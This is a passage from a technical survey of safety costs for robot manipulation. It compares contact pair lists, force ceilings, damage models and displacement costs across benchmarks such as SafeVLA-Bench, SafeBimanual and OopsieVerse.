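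A designer could avoid this loss of precision and still use roles by giving the robot's links separate roles, such as "fingers", "palm" and "arm", instead of the single role "robot". The list could then allow the fingers and palm, but not the arm, to touch the manipulated object. It would need exceptions for tasks such as carrying a large box, where the robot may have to use its forearms. Since SafeManip's monitor works on recordings, a researcher could apply the stricter list to existing rollouts and count the new violations in both the policies' attempts and the human demonstrations.

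## Harmful contact between permitted pairs

A pair list that permits contact between the gripper and a mug permits it however the gripper behaves. The fingers can crush the mug, poke it or let it slip, and the safety cost stays at zero. Such a list would catch only some of the five patterns that, according to *SafeBimanual*, cover over 96.2% of unsafe interactions between two arms:

| Pattern | Does the pair list charge it? |
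|---|---|
| The two grippers collide | Yes |
| The objects in the two grippers collide | Only if the cost includes held objects' contacts and the task doesn't require these two to touch |
| A gripper pokes or scratches the object | No |
| Two grippers tear an object they both hold | No |
| The arms are out of line, for example when one pours water beside the cup in the other | No, and there may be no contact at all |

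Removing gripper–object contact from the list would bring back the cost floor. Designers can instead attach a test to the exemption, as MoveIt's CONDITIONAL entries do. The fingers may then touch the mug only if the contact's force, geometry or timing is acceptable.

### Force ceilings

The simplest test is a limit on force. With $K_t$ as the contact pairs at step $t$ and $P$ as the pair list, the count from earlier gains a second term:

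$$c_t = \lvert K_t \setminus P \rvert + \bigl\lvert \{\, p \in K_t \cap P : f_t(p) > F_p \,\} \bigr\rvert$$

Here $f_t(p)$ is the force between the two bodies in pair $p$, and $F_p$ is the ceiling for that pair. If the ceiling for finger–mug is 20 newtons, a grip of 15 newtons adds 0 and a grip of 25 adds 1 at every step. The function has to add up the forces in all of a pair's rows before comparing the total with the ceiling. Otherwise a 40-newton grip spread over four contact points would be treated as four separate 10-newton contacts, each below the ceiling.

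Choosing $F_p$ is the hard part, because an egg and a drawer handle need very different values. *CompliantVLA-adaptor* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) used a single ceiling of 30 newtons for eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg, opening a drawer and putting a mug in a microwave. A trial failed if three readings in a row from a force sensor in the wrist exceeded the ceiling. Three VLA policies averaged a success rate of only 9.86% under this rule.

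The adaptor makes the arm less stiff. Its controller moves the hand as if a spring were pulling it toward the policy's target position, so a stiffer spring makes the hand push harder when a drawer jams. A vision-language model sets the stiffness from camera images, the instruction and force readings. The controller then multiplies the stiffness by a factor between 0.2 and 1 that falls when the measured force is too high. The adaptor raised average success to only 17.29%.

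The ceiling also misses crushing, because the sensor is at the wrist. Two fingers squeezing a mug push in opposite directions, so their forces cancel before reaching the sensor. The sensor doesn't register a forearm leaning on a shelf either, because the forearm is on the other side of it. It does register the hand or the mug pressing against something else, along with the weight of whatever the robot lifts. A 3-kilogram pan weighs about 29 newtons, which nearly reaches the ceiling unless the software subtracts it. In a simulator, the designer can avoid these problems by reading the finger–mug force from the contact table.

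How long "three times in a row" takes depends on how often the software reads the sensor. It takes 3 milliseconds at 1,000 readings a second, the rate of the adaptor's controller, but 150 milliseconds at 20 readings a second. A hard knock could easily last longer than 3 milliseconds but less than 150.

### Approach direction and grasp width

*SafeBimanual* has a cost for each of its five patterns, and all of them use positions instead of forces. The cost for poking is

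$$C_{\text{poke}} = \bigl\lVert (I - a a^\top)(k - p) \bigr\rVert$$

where $k$ is a chosen point on the object, $p$ is the tip of the gripper and $a$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction the gripper approaches from. The matrix $I - aa^\top$ removes the part of the gap that lies along the approach direction, which leaves only the sideways error. If the point is 5 centimetres ahead of the tip and 2 centimetres to the side, the cost is 0.02, in metres. The gripper lowers the cost by lining up with the point before it closes in.

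This cost has no term for speed, so it is zero even when the gripper rams the mug head-on. It also depends on a well-chosen point. If the point is on the mug's rim when the robot should take the handle, the cost guides the gripper to the wrong place.

For tearing, the cost uses the distance between the tips of the two grippers:

$$C_{\text{tear}} = \bigl(\lVert p_{\ell} - p_r \rVert - d_0\bigr)^2$$

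Here $p_\ell$ and $p_r$ are the left and right tips, and $d_0$ is the distance between them when the robot grasped the object. In its tests, *SafeBimanual* counts a change of more than 4 centimetres as tearing. Two grippers that hold a tray 30 centimetres apart can therefore drift to 33 centimetres without a violation. A cloth might survive that, but a ceramic tray would crack or slip out of a gripper before it stretched by 3 centimetres. The formula assumes that the object stays fixed in each gripper, so it can't distinguish cracking from slipping. Twisting the tray without changing the distance also adds nothing to the safety cost.

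These formulas guide a diffusion policy while it runs. Such a policy starts from random noise and refines it into a motion over several steps. *SafeBimanual* shifts the last few steps slightly in the direction that lowers the costs. Across eight simulated tasks and three policies, the share of episodes with at least one unsafe interaction fell from 43.9% to 25.0%.

To compute the costs, the robot must know where the object is, which takes extra tracking software outside a simulator. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the costs to train the policy beforehand, so that the trained policy no longer needs exact object positions. The policy practises on its own attempts, and each round of training shifts its actions towards lower cost, gently at first and then more strongly. *PACT* reports that violations fell by 31.0% on average and success rose by 30.7%.

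### Task phase and the release problem

The same contact can be fine at one point in a task and harmful at another. Fingers have to touch a mug to lift it, but they shouldn't bump it after putting it down. A designer can handle this with a separate list of permitted pairs for each phase of the task, such as reaching, carrying, releasing and retreating.

Phase rules can also penalize drops. An ordinary pair list can't, because it only penalizes contacts that occur, and a drop begins when a permitted contact ends. A phase rule can add 1 to the cost if the robot is supposed to be carrying the mug and its fingers aren't touching it. *SafeManip* includes a related failure, in which the robot releases an object before it is fully inside an enclosure.

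The difficulty is deciding when one phase ends and the next begins. *Robot link and Robot attached collision in MoveIt!*, a forum question by snowee (2018), shows how this can go wrong at release. The user's Jaco2 arm successfully picked up a cup to drop it somewhere else. But in about one in five attempts, when the program began to plan the drop, MoveIt reported a collision between the attached cup and a fingertip that was holding it.

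One possible cause is that the fingertip wasn't among the cup's *touch_links*. MoveIt would then report a collision whenever the fingertip overlapped the box that represented the cup in its model, and whether they overlapped could vary from one grasp to the next. Nobody posted a solution, and another user with a similar problem asked for one 18 months later.

A safety cost can have the same flaw if its exemption ends when the robot receives the command to let go. The fingers take a moment to open, and every step before they do would add cost. It is better to end the exemption when the fingers leave the cup, with a time limit so that the robot can't keep pushing the cup around.

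In simulation, the designer can work out the phase from contacts and object heights, but a real robot has to estimate it. *SafeBimanual* uses GPT-4o to choose which of its five costs apply at each stage. Zhang, Huang and colleagues use a vision-language model to label the phase as free motion, approaching, contact or retreat about once or twice a second. That is fast enough for adjusting stiffness, but a safety cost computed 20 times a second could use the wrong list for 10 to 20 steps after every phase change.

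### Force, movement and tilt limits in SafeVLA-Bench

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, combine several of these tests and apply them to recordings of existing benchmark tasks. They tested 18 policies on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and nine on kitchen tasks from RoboCasa-365, the collection that *SafeManip* also uses. Their eight limits are:

| What is limited | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm or gripper and furniture | 200 N |
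| Force between the held object and furniture | 200 N |
| Largest force in any contact | 200 N |
| Movement of a bystander object | 5 mm |
| Tilt of the held object while the robot carries it | 15° |
| Downward slip of the held object | 2 cm |
| Torque in any arm joint | 87 N·m |
| Contact between parts of the arm | None |

An episode is safe if it stays within every limit that applies to the task. A robot can fail under this benchmark for handling the right object too roughly, whereas *SafeManip* has no force threshold. Only the third of the three force limits covers a gripper squeezing its target.

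#### Where the 200 newtons come from

The force ceilings come from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits how hard a robot working close to people may press on parts of the human body. Fan and colleagues chose it so that the limit wouldn't depend on the policies they were testing, and they call it a proxy. But the simulated scenes contain no people, and a limit meant for people is a poor guide to what would damage crockery. Two hundred newtons is the weight of about 20 kilograms, so a gripper could crush an egg or a wine glass and stay well within the limit.

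The benchmark also has a 50-newton tier for fragile objects, but it wouldn't protect the egg because it limits the force between the held object and furniture, not between the gripper and the object. The tier is only an alternative setting for testing how sensitive the results are, so it doesn't affect the main scores.

The results depend heavily on the force ceiling. With a ceiling of 100 newtons, the average share of safe episodes falls from 78.1% to 60.9% on the tabletop tasks and from 49.1% to 26.3% in the kitchens. At 500 newtons, it rises to 87.0% and 76.8%. The forces are also approximate, because the simulator resolves contact once per step and smooths out short, hard impacts.

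#### Switching limits off with task tags

Some tasks require the robot to exceed a limit. Putting a wine bottle in a rack, for example, means tilting it by about 60°. Fan and colleagues handle this with tags that describe each task and its objects. Each limit requires certain tags to apply, and other tags switch it off. The tag for extreme tilt switches off the tilt limit for the wine bottle, and a tag for objects that can't spill does the same for an empty bowl. All 58 tasks use the same rules, so nobody has to write a separate list for each one.

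Each tag applies to the whole episode. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that if one part of a task switches off a limit, the benchmark can miss violations in other parts. One LIBERO task is to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Because the door has to move, the limit on moving bystander objects is off throughout, including while the robot carries the mug past other things on the table. Tagging each phase separately would fix this if the benchmark could reliably detect when the robot had finished with the mug and started on the door.

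In drawer-opening tasks, another of the benchmark's tags switches off the limit on force between the arm and furniture, since the robot has to pull the handle. But the general limit on the largest force in any contact still applies. It has the same ceiling and includes the handle, so a pull of 250 newtons still makes the episode unsafe. Neither furniture limit can change whether an episode counts as safe, because any force that breaks one also breaks the general limit.

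#### Scoring how bad a violation is

A yes-or-no rule treats a force of 201 newtons like one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore also give each violation a severity between 0 and 1. For an upper limit $\tau$ and a largest measured value $x$, the severity is

$$d = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0,\; x - \tau)}{s - \tau}\right)$$

where $s$ is the value at which they consider a violation clearly severe. For force, $\tau$ is 200 newtons and $s$ is 400. A contact of 201 newtons scores $1/200 = 0.005$. A contact of 500 newtons would score 1.5, so the formula caps it at 1. An episode's score is its worst violation, and a policy's score is the average over all its episodes, with safe ones counting as zero.

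Severity scores are comparable within one limit but not really across limits. A bystander object that moves by 10 millimetres scores 1, the same as a 400-newton impact. Fan and colleagues say that the severe values don't represent equal amounts of harm. Everything below a limit scores zero, including a 60-newton grasp that crushes an egg.

#### What the policies did

Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies had average success rates above 90%, yet 18–28% of their episodes were unsafe. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.8% of episodes but was also among the three policies that did badly under the 30-newton limit. The tests used different sets of tasks, but the gap suggests that success rates alone can miss a lot of excessive force.

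In the kitchens, 38–56% of successful episodes broke at least one limit. The most successful policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9% of its episodes but ranked sixth of nine in safety.

These numbers don't measure how often a gripper harmed the object it was supposed to handle. In the kitchens, 40.3% of episodes exceeded the general force limit, and roughly 45% of those broke neither furniture limit. Some of these may have involved hard grips, and others hard pulls on handles in tasks where the arm–furniture limit was off. Separate results for gripper–target contact would distinguish these cases.

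Most excessive forces were brief. In a typical tabletop episode that broke the general force limit, the longest stretch above 200 newtons was one step, or 50 milliseconds, and in the kitchens it was four steps. *SafeManip*'s one-second rule would not flag contacts that short, even if the pair were forbidden.

Some tasks may have a safety cost that no policy can avoid. When the robot had to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful attempt by every policy broke a limit. On 15 of the 58 tasks, every policy broke a limit in at least 20% of its successes. Fan and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the violations are unavoidable, since all the policies could share a flaw. The results do identify tasks whose limits somebody should check.

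#### Slips in simulation and on a real arm

The slip limit should detect when a gripper loses hold of its target, but no policy broke the limit in any of the tabletop tests. This may be because a slip counts only if the object is more than 2 centimetres below a baseline height while the gripper is touching it. If the baseline is the object's height before the lift, an object that slides from 20 centimetres above the table to 10 is still well above the baseline, so the limit would almost never apply to an object that started on a table.

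Objects did slip in a small test on a real SO-101 arm. The robot tried 40 times to put packaged food or drinks in a box, and one of the researchers judged the attempts from video. The robot succeeded 26 times. In four of those successes, the object slipped or fell before the robot was supposed to release it but still landed in the box. The arm had no calibrated force sensor, so the researchers couldn't measure how hard it gripped.

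#### Training on the safety labels

Fan and colleagues also used the limits to train a policy called π0.5. They collected 1,600 attempts at ten tabletop tasks and formed 607 pairs, each with a safe success and an unsafe one from the same starting position. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two examples. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

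In the three DPO runs, 94.5%, 89.5% and 88.5% of episodes were safe. Training on safe successes without preference pairs reached between 86.0% and 88.0%, so DPO's advantage is clearer in the best run than in the other two.

Nearly all the unsafe successes in the training data were unsafe because the robot had moved a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, so the policy probably didn't learn to grip more gently. An ordinary pair list could often have caught these movements. Nobody has yet shown the same improvement for crushing or poking, and doing so would require force data with a ceiling much lower than 200 newtons.

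### Measuring damage

A simulator can track how much damage each object has taken instead of applying one ceiling to every object. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives every link of every object, including the robot, a health value that starts at 100. An object's health is that of its most damaged link. The framework includes 32 household tasks in two simulators, and in one simulator it also models damage from heat and liquids.

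For damage from contact, it first splits the forces on a link into two parts. $F_\parallel$ is the part in line with the link's acceleration, which is large when something knocks the object away. $F_\perp$ is the rest, which is large when something squeezes it. The health lost at each step is

$$d = \Lambda \max\bigl(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0\bigr)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how sensitive the object is to knocks, and $\beta$ sets how sensitive it is to squeezing. A paper cup would have a high $\beta$, since it survives a fall better than a tight grip. $E$ is the load the object can take without damage, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up beyond that.

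Suppose a mug has $\alpha = \beta = 1$, $E = 25$ newtons and $\Lambda = 0.5$, and the robot lifts it with two fingers that each press with 15 newtons. The formula adds the sizes of the two forces, which would cancel at a wrist sensor, so the load is 30 newtons if we ignore the small force that holds the mug up. The mug then loses 2.5 points per step. With 10 newtons per finger, it loses nothing. If the forearm knocks the mug away with 45 newtons for a single step, the mug loses 10 points.

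Fan and colleagues describe the pass mark as a health above 95 for every object, so the mug in the example would fail after two steps of the tighter grip. The formula runs at every physics step, so halving the simulator's step length doubles the damage from the same squeeze unless someone also halves $\Lambda$.

### Does a good damage measure make the pair list unnecessary?

There is a good case for measuring damage instead of listing permitted contacts. The web page for the University of Texas at Austin's *OopsieVerse* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up an egg and cracks it. A list of permitted pairs allows that grasp, but a damage measure penalizes it. A careful grasp causes no damage, so the task has no unavoidable cost and no contact needs an exemption. The same settings work whether the egg is the target or a bystander object, because it breaks just as easily in both cases.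 The robot can also rest its forearm lightly on a shelf or nudge a jar aside without a penalty, as a person often would.

But the designer still has to write a list, now of load limits for objects instead of permitted pairs. Balaji and colleagues set these values by hand. If someone gives a wine glass the values for a steel pan, the robot can break the glass without adding to the safety cost, just as it could if the glass were left off a forbidden list. Vision-language models might help to fill in the values. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour had several models rate the risk of damage in 100 images of imminent collisions, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings were plausible across eight categories of object, but they differed between models and were not load limits in newtons.

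Contact can be harmful even if it breaks nothing. A gripper that touches raw chicken and then a clean plate contaminates the plate without damaging it. A robot can also push a glass to the edge of a table without damaging the glass. A pair list can penalize both actions by forbidding contact between the gripper and the plate or the glass.

The pair list also has an advantage in training. Fan and colleagues found that forces tend to exceed the ceiling with little build-up. A policy penalized only for damage may therefore get no signal until it hits the vase hard enough to break it. Under a pair list, it is penalized for brushing against the vase, which happens more often and is a useful warning. The simulator also only has to detect that two bodies touched, not exactly how hard.

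So a damage measure seems better suited to testing the permitted pairs than to replacing the list. The robot has to touch the egg, so how hard it does so matters, but it doesn't have to touch the vase at all. A designer could keep the two costs separate and give each its own budget, such as five steps of contact outside the list and one point of lost health for the egg.

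## Clutter, pushing and knock-on damage

Adding force limits makes a pair list stricter, but in a crowded cupboard the list may already be too strict. A forearm that nudges a cereal box aside adds to the safety cost even if the nudge does no harm. But a box the robot pushes can knock over a glass without adding to the cost, because neither object is part of the robot.

### Four cases that a fixed list gets wrong

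Suppose a list permits the fingers to touch the target object and the drawer handle. Any other contact by the robot or a held object adds to the cost.

| What happens | Contact pair | Charged? | A sensible person's view | What a policy might learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forearm brushes a cereal box aside to reach a jar at the back | forearm–box | Yes | Fine, if the box stays upright | Leave the jar, or take a long detour |
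| The forearm closes a drawer while the hand holds a plate | forearm–drawer | Yes | Fine | Put the plate down first, or leave the drawer open |
| The robot carries a large box against its body | torso–box | Yes | Safer than holding it at arm's length | Hold it by the fingers alone, or don't lift it |
| The fingers push the target box, which knocks over a glass | finger–box, box–glass | No | Careless | Push without regard for what is behind the box |

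The last column is inferred, because the evidence below comes from planners, controllers and policies trained by imitation, not from policies trained with a safety cost based on a pair list.

A designer can fix the first three cases by adding entries to the list, but an entry that permits forearm–box contact, for example, also lets the robot sweep the box off the shelf.

The fourth case is harder to fix. If the box is a bystander object, the push adds to the cost, but by the same amount whether or not the glass falls. Counting a held object's contacts, as SafeManip does, doesn't cover a box that the robot only pushes. When touching a glass with the fingers adds to the cost, a policy could exploit this gap by pushing the glass aside with a mug the robot is allowed to touch.

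### The price of forbidding incidental contact

People often touch things with their forearms when they reach into a shelf or a refrigerator. In *Manipulation in Clutter with Whole-Arm Tactile Sensing*, Jain, Killpack and colleagues (2013) built a robot controller that similarly does not penalize contact anywhere on the arm, as long as the force stays below a limit. They point out that as a space becomes more cluttered, fewer paths avoid all contact, and eventually there may be none.

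*IMPACT* (Ling, Owalekar and colleagues, 2025) measured how a ban on such contact affects a robot arm's success at reaching a target on a crowded table. It tested three path planners in 20 simulated scenes under three rules. The first rule forbade all contact with other objects, and the second allowed all contact without penalty. Under the third, GPT-4o scored each object from 0 to 10, with higher scores for objects that would tolerate contact less well, so a toy bear might get 3 and a wine glass 8. The table shows the success rates.

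| Planner | No contact allowed | All contact free | Contact graded by object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 15.75% | 65.00% | 73.75% |
| RRT | 28.75% | 44.50% | 57.25% |
| RRT* | 26.50% | 42.50% | 50.75% |

With every planner, more than half of the improvement came from allowing contact at all, and the rest came from knowing which objects to avoid. The benefit of grading may be somewhat overstated, because the planner in the last column minimized the same grades that were used to judge success. An attempt counted as a success only if the grades of the objects the robot hit added up to less than 10.

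The ban didn't prevent contact either. With A*, the robot touched other objects for an average of 5.14 seconds under the ban and 4.18 seconds with graded contact. Ling and colleagues explain that the arm sometimes couldn't follow the planned path and came too close to obstacles. So some failures under the ban came from poor execution rather than the lack of a collision-free path.

Twenty-five people also compared videos of the robot's motions. For the RRT planner, viewers preferred graded contact in 11 of 20 comparisons and the contact ban in six, with no preference in three. This supports allowing some contact, but not by a wide margin.

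Other work has tested scenes where the robot has to touch objects. In *A Tactile-based Interactive Motion Planner for Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2025), a robot explored a cabinet that had no collision-free path. By pushing against objects, it enlarged the space it could move in by 37.5%. The force at first contact was about 1 newton.

A designer can also permit contact by robot part rather than by object. *HyReach* (Kamtikar, Koe and colleagues, 2026) puts a soft, bendable segment on the end of a rigid arm. Its planner checks 50 points along the arm and allows a limited number on the soft segment, but none on the rigid links, to be inside an obstacle. This arm touched a target fruit on a plant in 8 of 11 trials, compared with 2 of 11 for a rigid arm. The two arms differed in hardware as well as in the contact rule, so the comparison doesn't show how much permitting contact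 helped by itself.

### Do robots really freeze, detour and shove?

#### Freezing and detours

Researchers have observed both freezing and detours in robots that avoid collisions. *Close&Safe* (2026) compared controllers that keep an arm clear of obstacles while it follows a planned path, for example to clean or scan a surface. Two controllers halted when they reached a concave pocket between obstacles. A third, CollisionIK, stayed too far away and completed 70.1% of the planned motion in easy scenarios but only 35.9% in hard ones. The researchers tuned every controller for each scenario, so poor settings don't explain these failures.

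In *Learning to Nudge* (Jin, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a robot stalled for a slightly different reason. It was allowed to touch objects but not to tilt any of them by more than 15°. A *safety filter*, a program that blocks risky actions, estimated whether the robot could still stay within that limit. The first version of the filter treated a slight push against a bottle as unsafe, and the robot often stalled. After further training, the filter allowed the push. The tilt limit was the same throughout, so a safety cost that permits contact can still make a robot stall if the filter overestimates the danger.

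A policy trained on a pair list could freeze in the same way, but unlike the planners under Ling and colleagues' ban, it would have a budget for contact. At 20 steps a second, a budget of five steps would let it brush past a box for a quarter of a second.

#### Shoving with an exempt object

The closest evidence on shoving comes from LAPP, a planning method that Ling and colleagues compared with their own. LAPP takes an instruction that names the objects the robot may hit, much like a pair list written in words. In one scene, where the robot was allowed to hit a pitcher and a sugar box, it pushed the pitcher along and never reached the mug behind. Fragile objects moved an average of 9.22 centimetres with LAPP and 2.51 centimetres for graded contact with A*.

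Ling and colleagues describe this kind of pushing as common with LAPP. It shows that a robot permitted to hit an object may not account for where the object goes. But LAPP wasn't trained on a cost that exempts objects, so the pushing isn't evidence that a policy would learn to push things with an exempt object to lower its cost.

*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot knocking over a bottle with an object it is carrying. The robot had learned from demonstrations, without any safety cost, so this was an accident and not a way around a rule.

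#### Checking what a pushed object will hit

Ling and colleagues' planner looks for knock-on collisions before the robot pushes anything. For each point where the gripper could push an object, it samples several slightly different pushes and checks what the object would run into. Each outcome $i$ gets a safety score $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and a weight $l_i$ for how likely it is. The average score is

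$$f = \frac{\sum_i l_i u_i}{\sum_i l_i}$$

and the planner combines it with the object's grade $M$:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)(10 - 10f)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much the object's own grade matters. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the object is a toy bear with a grade of 3. If every sampled push is safe, $f$ is 1 and the bear's cost is 1.5. If most pushes would send the bear into a wine glass and $f$ is 0.1, the cost is 6. The bear's cost can therefore depend on which side the robot pushes it from.

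Without this check, the A* planner's success rate with graded contact fell from 73.75% to 57.5%, and the average distance fragile objects moved rose from 2.51 to 3.82 centimetres. A pair list can't make this distinction, because the robot and the bear are the same pair whichever direction the contact comes from.

### Charging consequences instead of contacts

The main alternative to listing contacts is to charge for what happens to the objects. Agboh and Dogar (2021), in *Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution*, used such a cost for a robot that reaches for an item at the back of a shelf. Leaving out a small term for smooth motion, the cost of a step is

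$$L_t = 200\,c_{\text{static}} + 1000\,c_{\text{move}} + 200\,c_{\text{topple}}$$

The three parts are:

- **Static objects:** $c_{\text{static}}$ is 1 if the robot hits something fixed, such as the shelf wall, and 0 otherwise.
- **Displacement:** $c_{\text{move}}$ adds up the squared change in the position and velocity of every movable object since the previous step.
- **Toppling:** $c_{\text{topple}}$ is the number of objects that have toppled.

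The planner accepts a motion only if its total cost is below 50. One step of contact with the shelf wall adds 200, as does one toppled object, so in practice the planner rejects any motion that involves either. It can, however, accept a little displacement in order to reach the target.

#### Why gentle pushing is cheap

The cost has no term for contact between the robot and a movable object, so it penalises only the resulting movement. Because the movement is squared, small movements add very little to the cost. If we measure distance in metres and ignore the velocity part, pushing a box 10 centimetres in a single step adds $1000 \times 0.1^2 = 10$. Pushing it the same distance in five steps of 2 centimetres adds $5 \times 1000 \times 0.02^2 = 2$, so the cost favours pushing slowly.

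This depends on measuring movement from one step to the next, as the formula does. Agboh and Dogar's verbal description instead uses displacement from an object's initial position. By that measure, a box that had moved would keep adding cost after it stopped, as a vase does under Safety-Gymnasium's displacement rule.

The cost also covers knock-on damage, because an object's movement or toppling counts whatever caused it. If the robot pushes a box into a glass and the glass falls over, the cost rises by 200 for every step the glass spends on its side. Dropping something off the shelf also adds a lot to the cost, even without a separate term for it. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so a falling can drops about 20 centimetres in the first step and 59 in the second, which would add about 38 and 346 to the cost.

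#### The cost still needs a list

This cost handles the cereal box and the glass, but not the drawer. If the designer classes the drawer as static, closing it with either the forearm or the fingers adds 200 to the cost at each step. To permit either, the designer has to class the drawer as movable. Classing objects as static or movable therefore creates a kind of exemption list, although it is shorter than a list of pairs.

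Agboh and Dogar tested five planning and control methods in 20 real scenes with objects on a shelf in front of the target. Their best method succeeded about 35 percentage points more often than carrying out a plan without checking on the objects along the way. All the methods used this cost, so the tests show that robots can reach into clutter with it, but not whether it works better than a contact cost.

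In one of the failures, a box was supposed to move out of the way, as it had in simulation, but ended up in the gripper. This shows a weakness of planning by consequences. A planner that permits pushing has to predict where the box will go, while one that avoids contact needs only the box's current position.

### How much movement is too much?

Benchmarks often replace the graded displacement cost with a limit. In *RoboPRO*, moving a bystander object more than 1 centimetre or turning it more than 0.1 radians (about 6°) counts as a collision, as does sustained contact with furniture at more than 10 newtons. Li, Eret and colleagues argue that counting every touch exaggerates the danger, because a 2-millimetre nudge to a cup counts the same as sweeping it off the table. They don't report how many collisions an ordinary contact count would have found in the same tests, so the size of the exaggeration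 is unknown.

Three VLA policies were tested on 80 household tasks for a two-armed robot. The cluttered scenes had 6 to 15 extra objects, placed where the arms would normally pass.

| Policy | Success, clean | Success without collision, clean | Success, cluttered | Success without collision, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 70% | 66% | 61% | 48% |
| π0 | 60% | 56% | 47% | 33% |
| X-VLA | 50% | 47% | 40% | 28% |

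In cluttered scenes, a fifth to a third of successful attempts included a collision. Nearly all of the increase in collisions came from the robot moving bystander objects, which it did in 3% of episodes in clean scenes and 27–37% in cluttered ones. Collisions with furniture hardly changed. Most of the harm appeared with the first six objects.

These figures don't measure how much performance a robot loses when contact is forbidden. A motion planner that avoids collisions had produced the demonstrations for every task, including 100 in cluttered scenes, so a robot could usually do these tasks without disturbing anything. Training on cluttered demonstrations also helped. On 12 selected tasks, π0.5 succeeded without a collision in 38.3% of cluttered episodes after training only on cluttered demonstrations, and in 15.8% after training only on clean ones.

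How far an object should be allowed to move depends on the object and the purpose of the test. Ling and colleagues let fragile objects move by up to 10 centimetres, while RoboPRO allows 1 centimetre and SafeVLA-Bench allows 5 millimetres. Five millimetres is strict for a cereal box in a full cupboard, but 10 centimetres could take a wine glass off the edge of a shelf. Jin and colleagues' tilt limit avoids this problem for objects on a level surface, because a box can slide any distance if it stays upright. However, it doesn't penalize sliding the box to the edge of the shelf.

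### Harm that movement doesn't reveal

A cost based on movement misses harm that leaves objects where they are. If a vase is wedged against a shelf wall, a gripper can scratch it without moving it. A robot could also press a hot pan against a plastic bottle and melt it. Some of Agboh and Dogar's successful plans push the target against the shelf wall so that the gripper can close around it. This works well for a can, but it would squash a ripe tomato while barely changing the cost.

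This kind of cost has no suitable class for people. If a designer classes a person's arm as a movable object, pushing it 2 centimetres in one step adds only 0.4 to the cost, and pinning it against a wall adds nothing once the arm stops moving. Classing the person as static forbids all contact. That is better for a robot that puts away dishes, but it rules out handing somebody a cup if their fingers touch the gripper. A contact rule for people is a safer starting point than a movement rule, because a robot can hurt someone without moving them.

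Penalizing movement can also bring back the cost floor if the task requires the robot to move something. The problem hardly arises in Agboh and Dogar's task, which ends just before the robot lifts the target. If the robot went on to carry the target 40 centimetres in ten equal steps, the displacement term would add $10 \times 1000 \times 0.04^2 = 16$, almost a third of the limit of 50. As with SafeVLA's object cost, exempting the target while the robot holds it fixes this.

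Sometimes the robot also has to move an object that isn't the target. In one task in *SPICE* (2026), a horizontal branch blocks the way to the target, and the robot succeeds only if it pushes the branch down by at least 5 centimetres before reaching the target. Under RoboPRO's limit of 1 centimetre, every success would count as a collision. The researchers watched for harm in other ways, stopping a trial if the robot kept pressing without changing its motion, or moved repeatedly for more than 5 seconds without getting free of the contact.

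### Tasks that use the whole body

For some tasks, the robot has to use so much of its body that a list of permitted links serves little purpose. In *Sumo* (Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026), Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, moved objects too large or heavy for the arm alone. One task was to stand a 15-kilogram tyre upright, although the arm can lift at most 11 kilograms. Spot used its arm, torso and legs together and succeeded in all ten attempts. Across eight tasks with tyres, barriers, a chair and other bulky objects, it succeeded in 72 of 80 attempts.

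A pair list that permitted only the gripper to touch the tyre would penalise much of the contact that makes this possible. Permitting every link to touch it would remove those penalties, but the list could then protect only the other things in the room.

*Sumo* uses costs that don't refer to contact pairs. Twenty times a second, a planner simulates 32 possible motions over the next 1.5 seconds and uses the best ones to update its plan. The planner adds 2,500 to a motion's cost if the robot's torso drops below 35 centimetres, which indicates a fall. Some tasks also penalize moving the object too fast or tipping it over while dragging it.

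For the chair and the traffic cone, the cost also rewards the robot for keeping its torso away from the object, up to a set distance, so that the robot doesn't trample it. The robot can still lean on the chair if doing so helps enough to outweigh the lost reward. Zhang, Sorokin and colleagues report that it used both its arm and its body to stand the chair up.

In another task, the robot's load has to touch the object being protected. Spot must stack one tyre on top of another, so penalizing contact between the two tyres would penalize success. The cost instead penalizes the speed and rotation of the bottom tyre, so the top tyre may rest on it but shouldn't push it away.

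These tests used sturdy objects with no glasses nearby, so they don't show how well the approach protects fragile bystander objects. The planner would also miss a glass that fell two seconds after a push, because it predicts only 1.5 seconds ahead.

The real-world tests in *Sumo* and in Agboh and Dogar relied on motion-capture systems to track objects. In an ordinary kitchen, a robot would have to use its own cameras to detect that a glass behind the cereal box had moved by a centimetre.

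## Filling in the list for a new task

SafeManip derives the permitted contacts from a task's success condition, which someone has to write first. A robot that accepts any instruction will get tasks for which nobody has written a condition or a list. If a person tells it to push a box with a blackboard eraser, for example, something has to determine that the eraser should touch the box and the fingers should not.

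Researchers have tried four ways to get this information:

| Source | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A recording of a person doing the task | A label for each body part at each moment | Copying contacts that the person only happened to make |
| A language model | The instruction, an image and a menu of cost terms | Cost terms and the objects that may move | Leaving out an object, or keeping a term for too long |
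| Perception at run time | Camera images, plus the instruction or the policy's internal signals | An object to avoid or an object to exempt | Choosing the wrong object |
| A learned cost predictor | The current scene and the planned actions | The probability of a violation at each step | Repeating the gaps in its training labels |

### Labels from recorded motion

A recording of a person carrying a box shows roughly which parts of the body touch it. Xu, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *InterMimic*, use such recordings to train simulated human figures. Their method gives every body part one of three labels at each moment:

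- **Encouraged:** the person seems to be touching the object, and this body part is at most 5 millimetres further from it than the closest point on the body.
- **Penalized:** the body part is more than 10 centimetres from the object and isn't touching the ground. (The threshold is 0.1, presumably in metres.)
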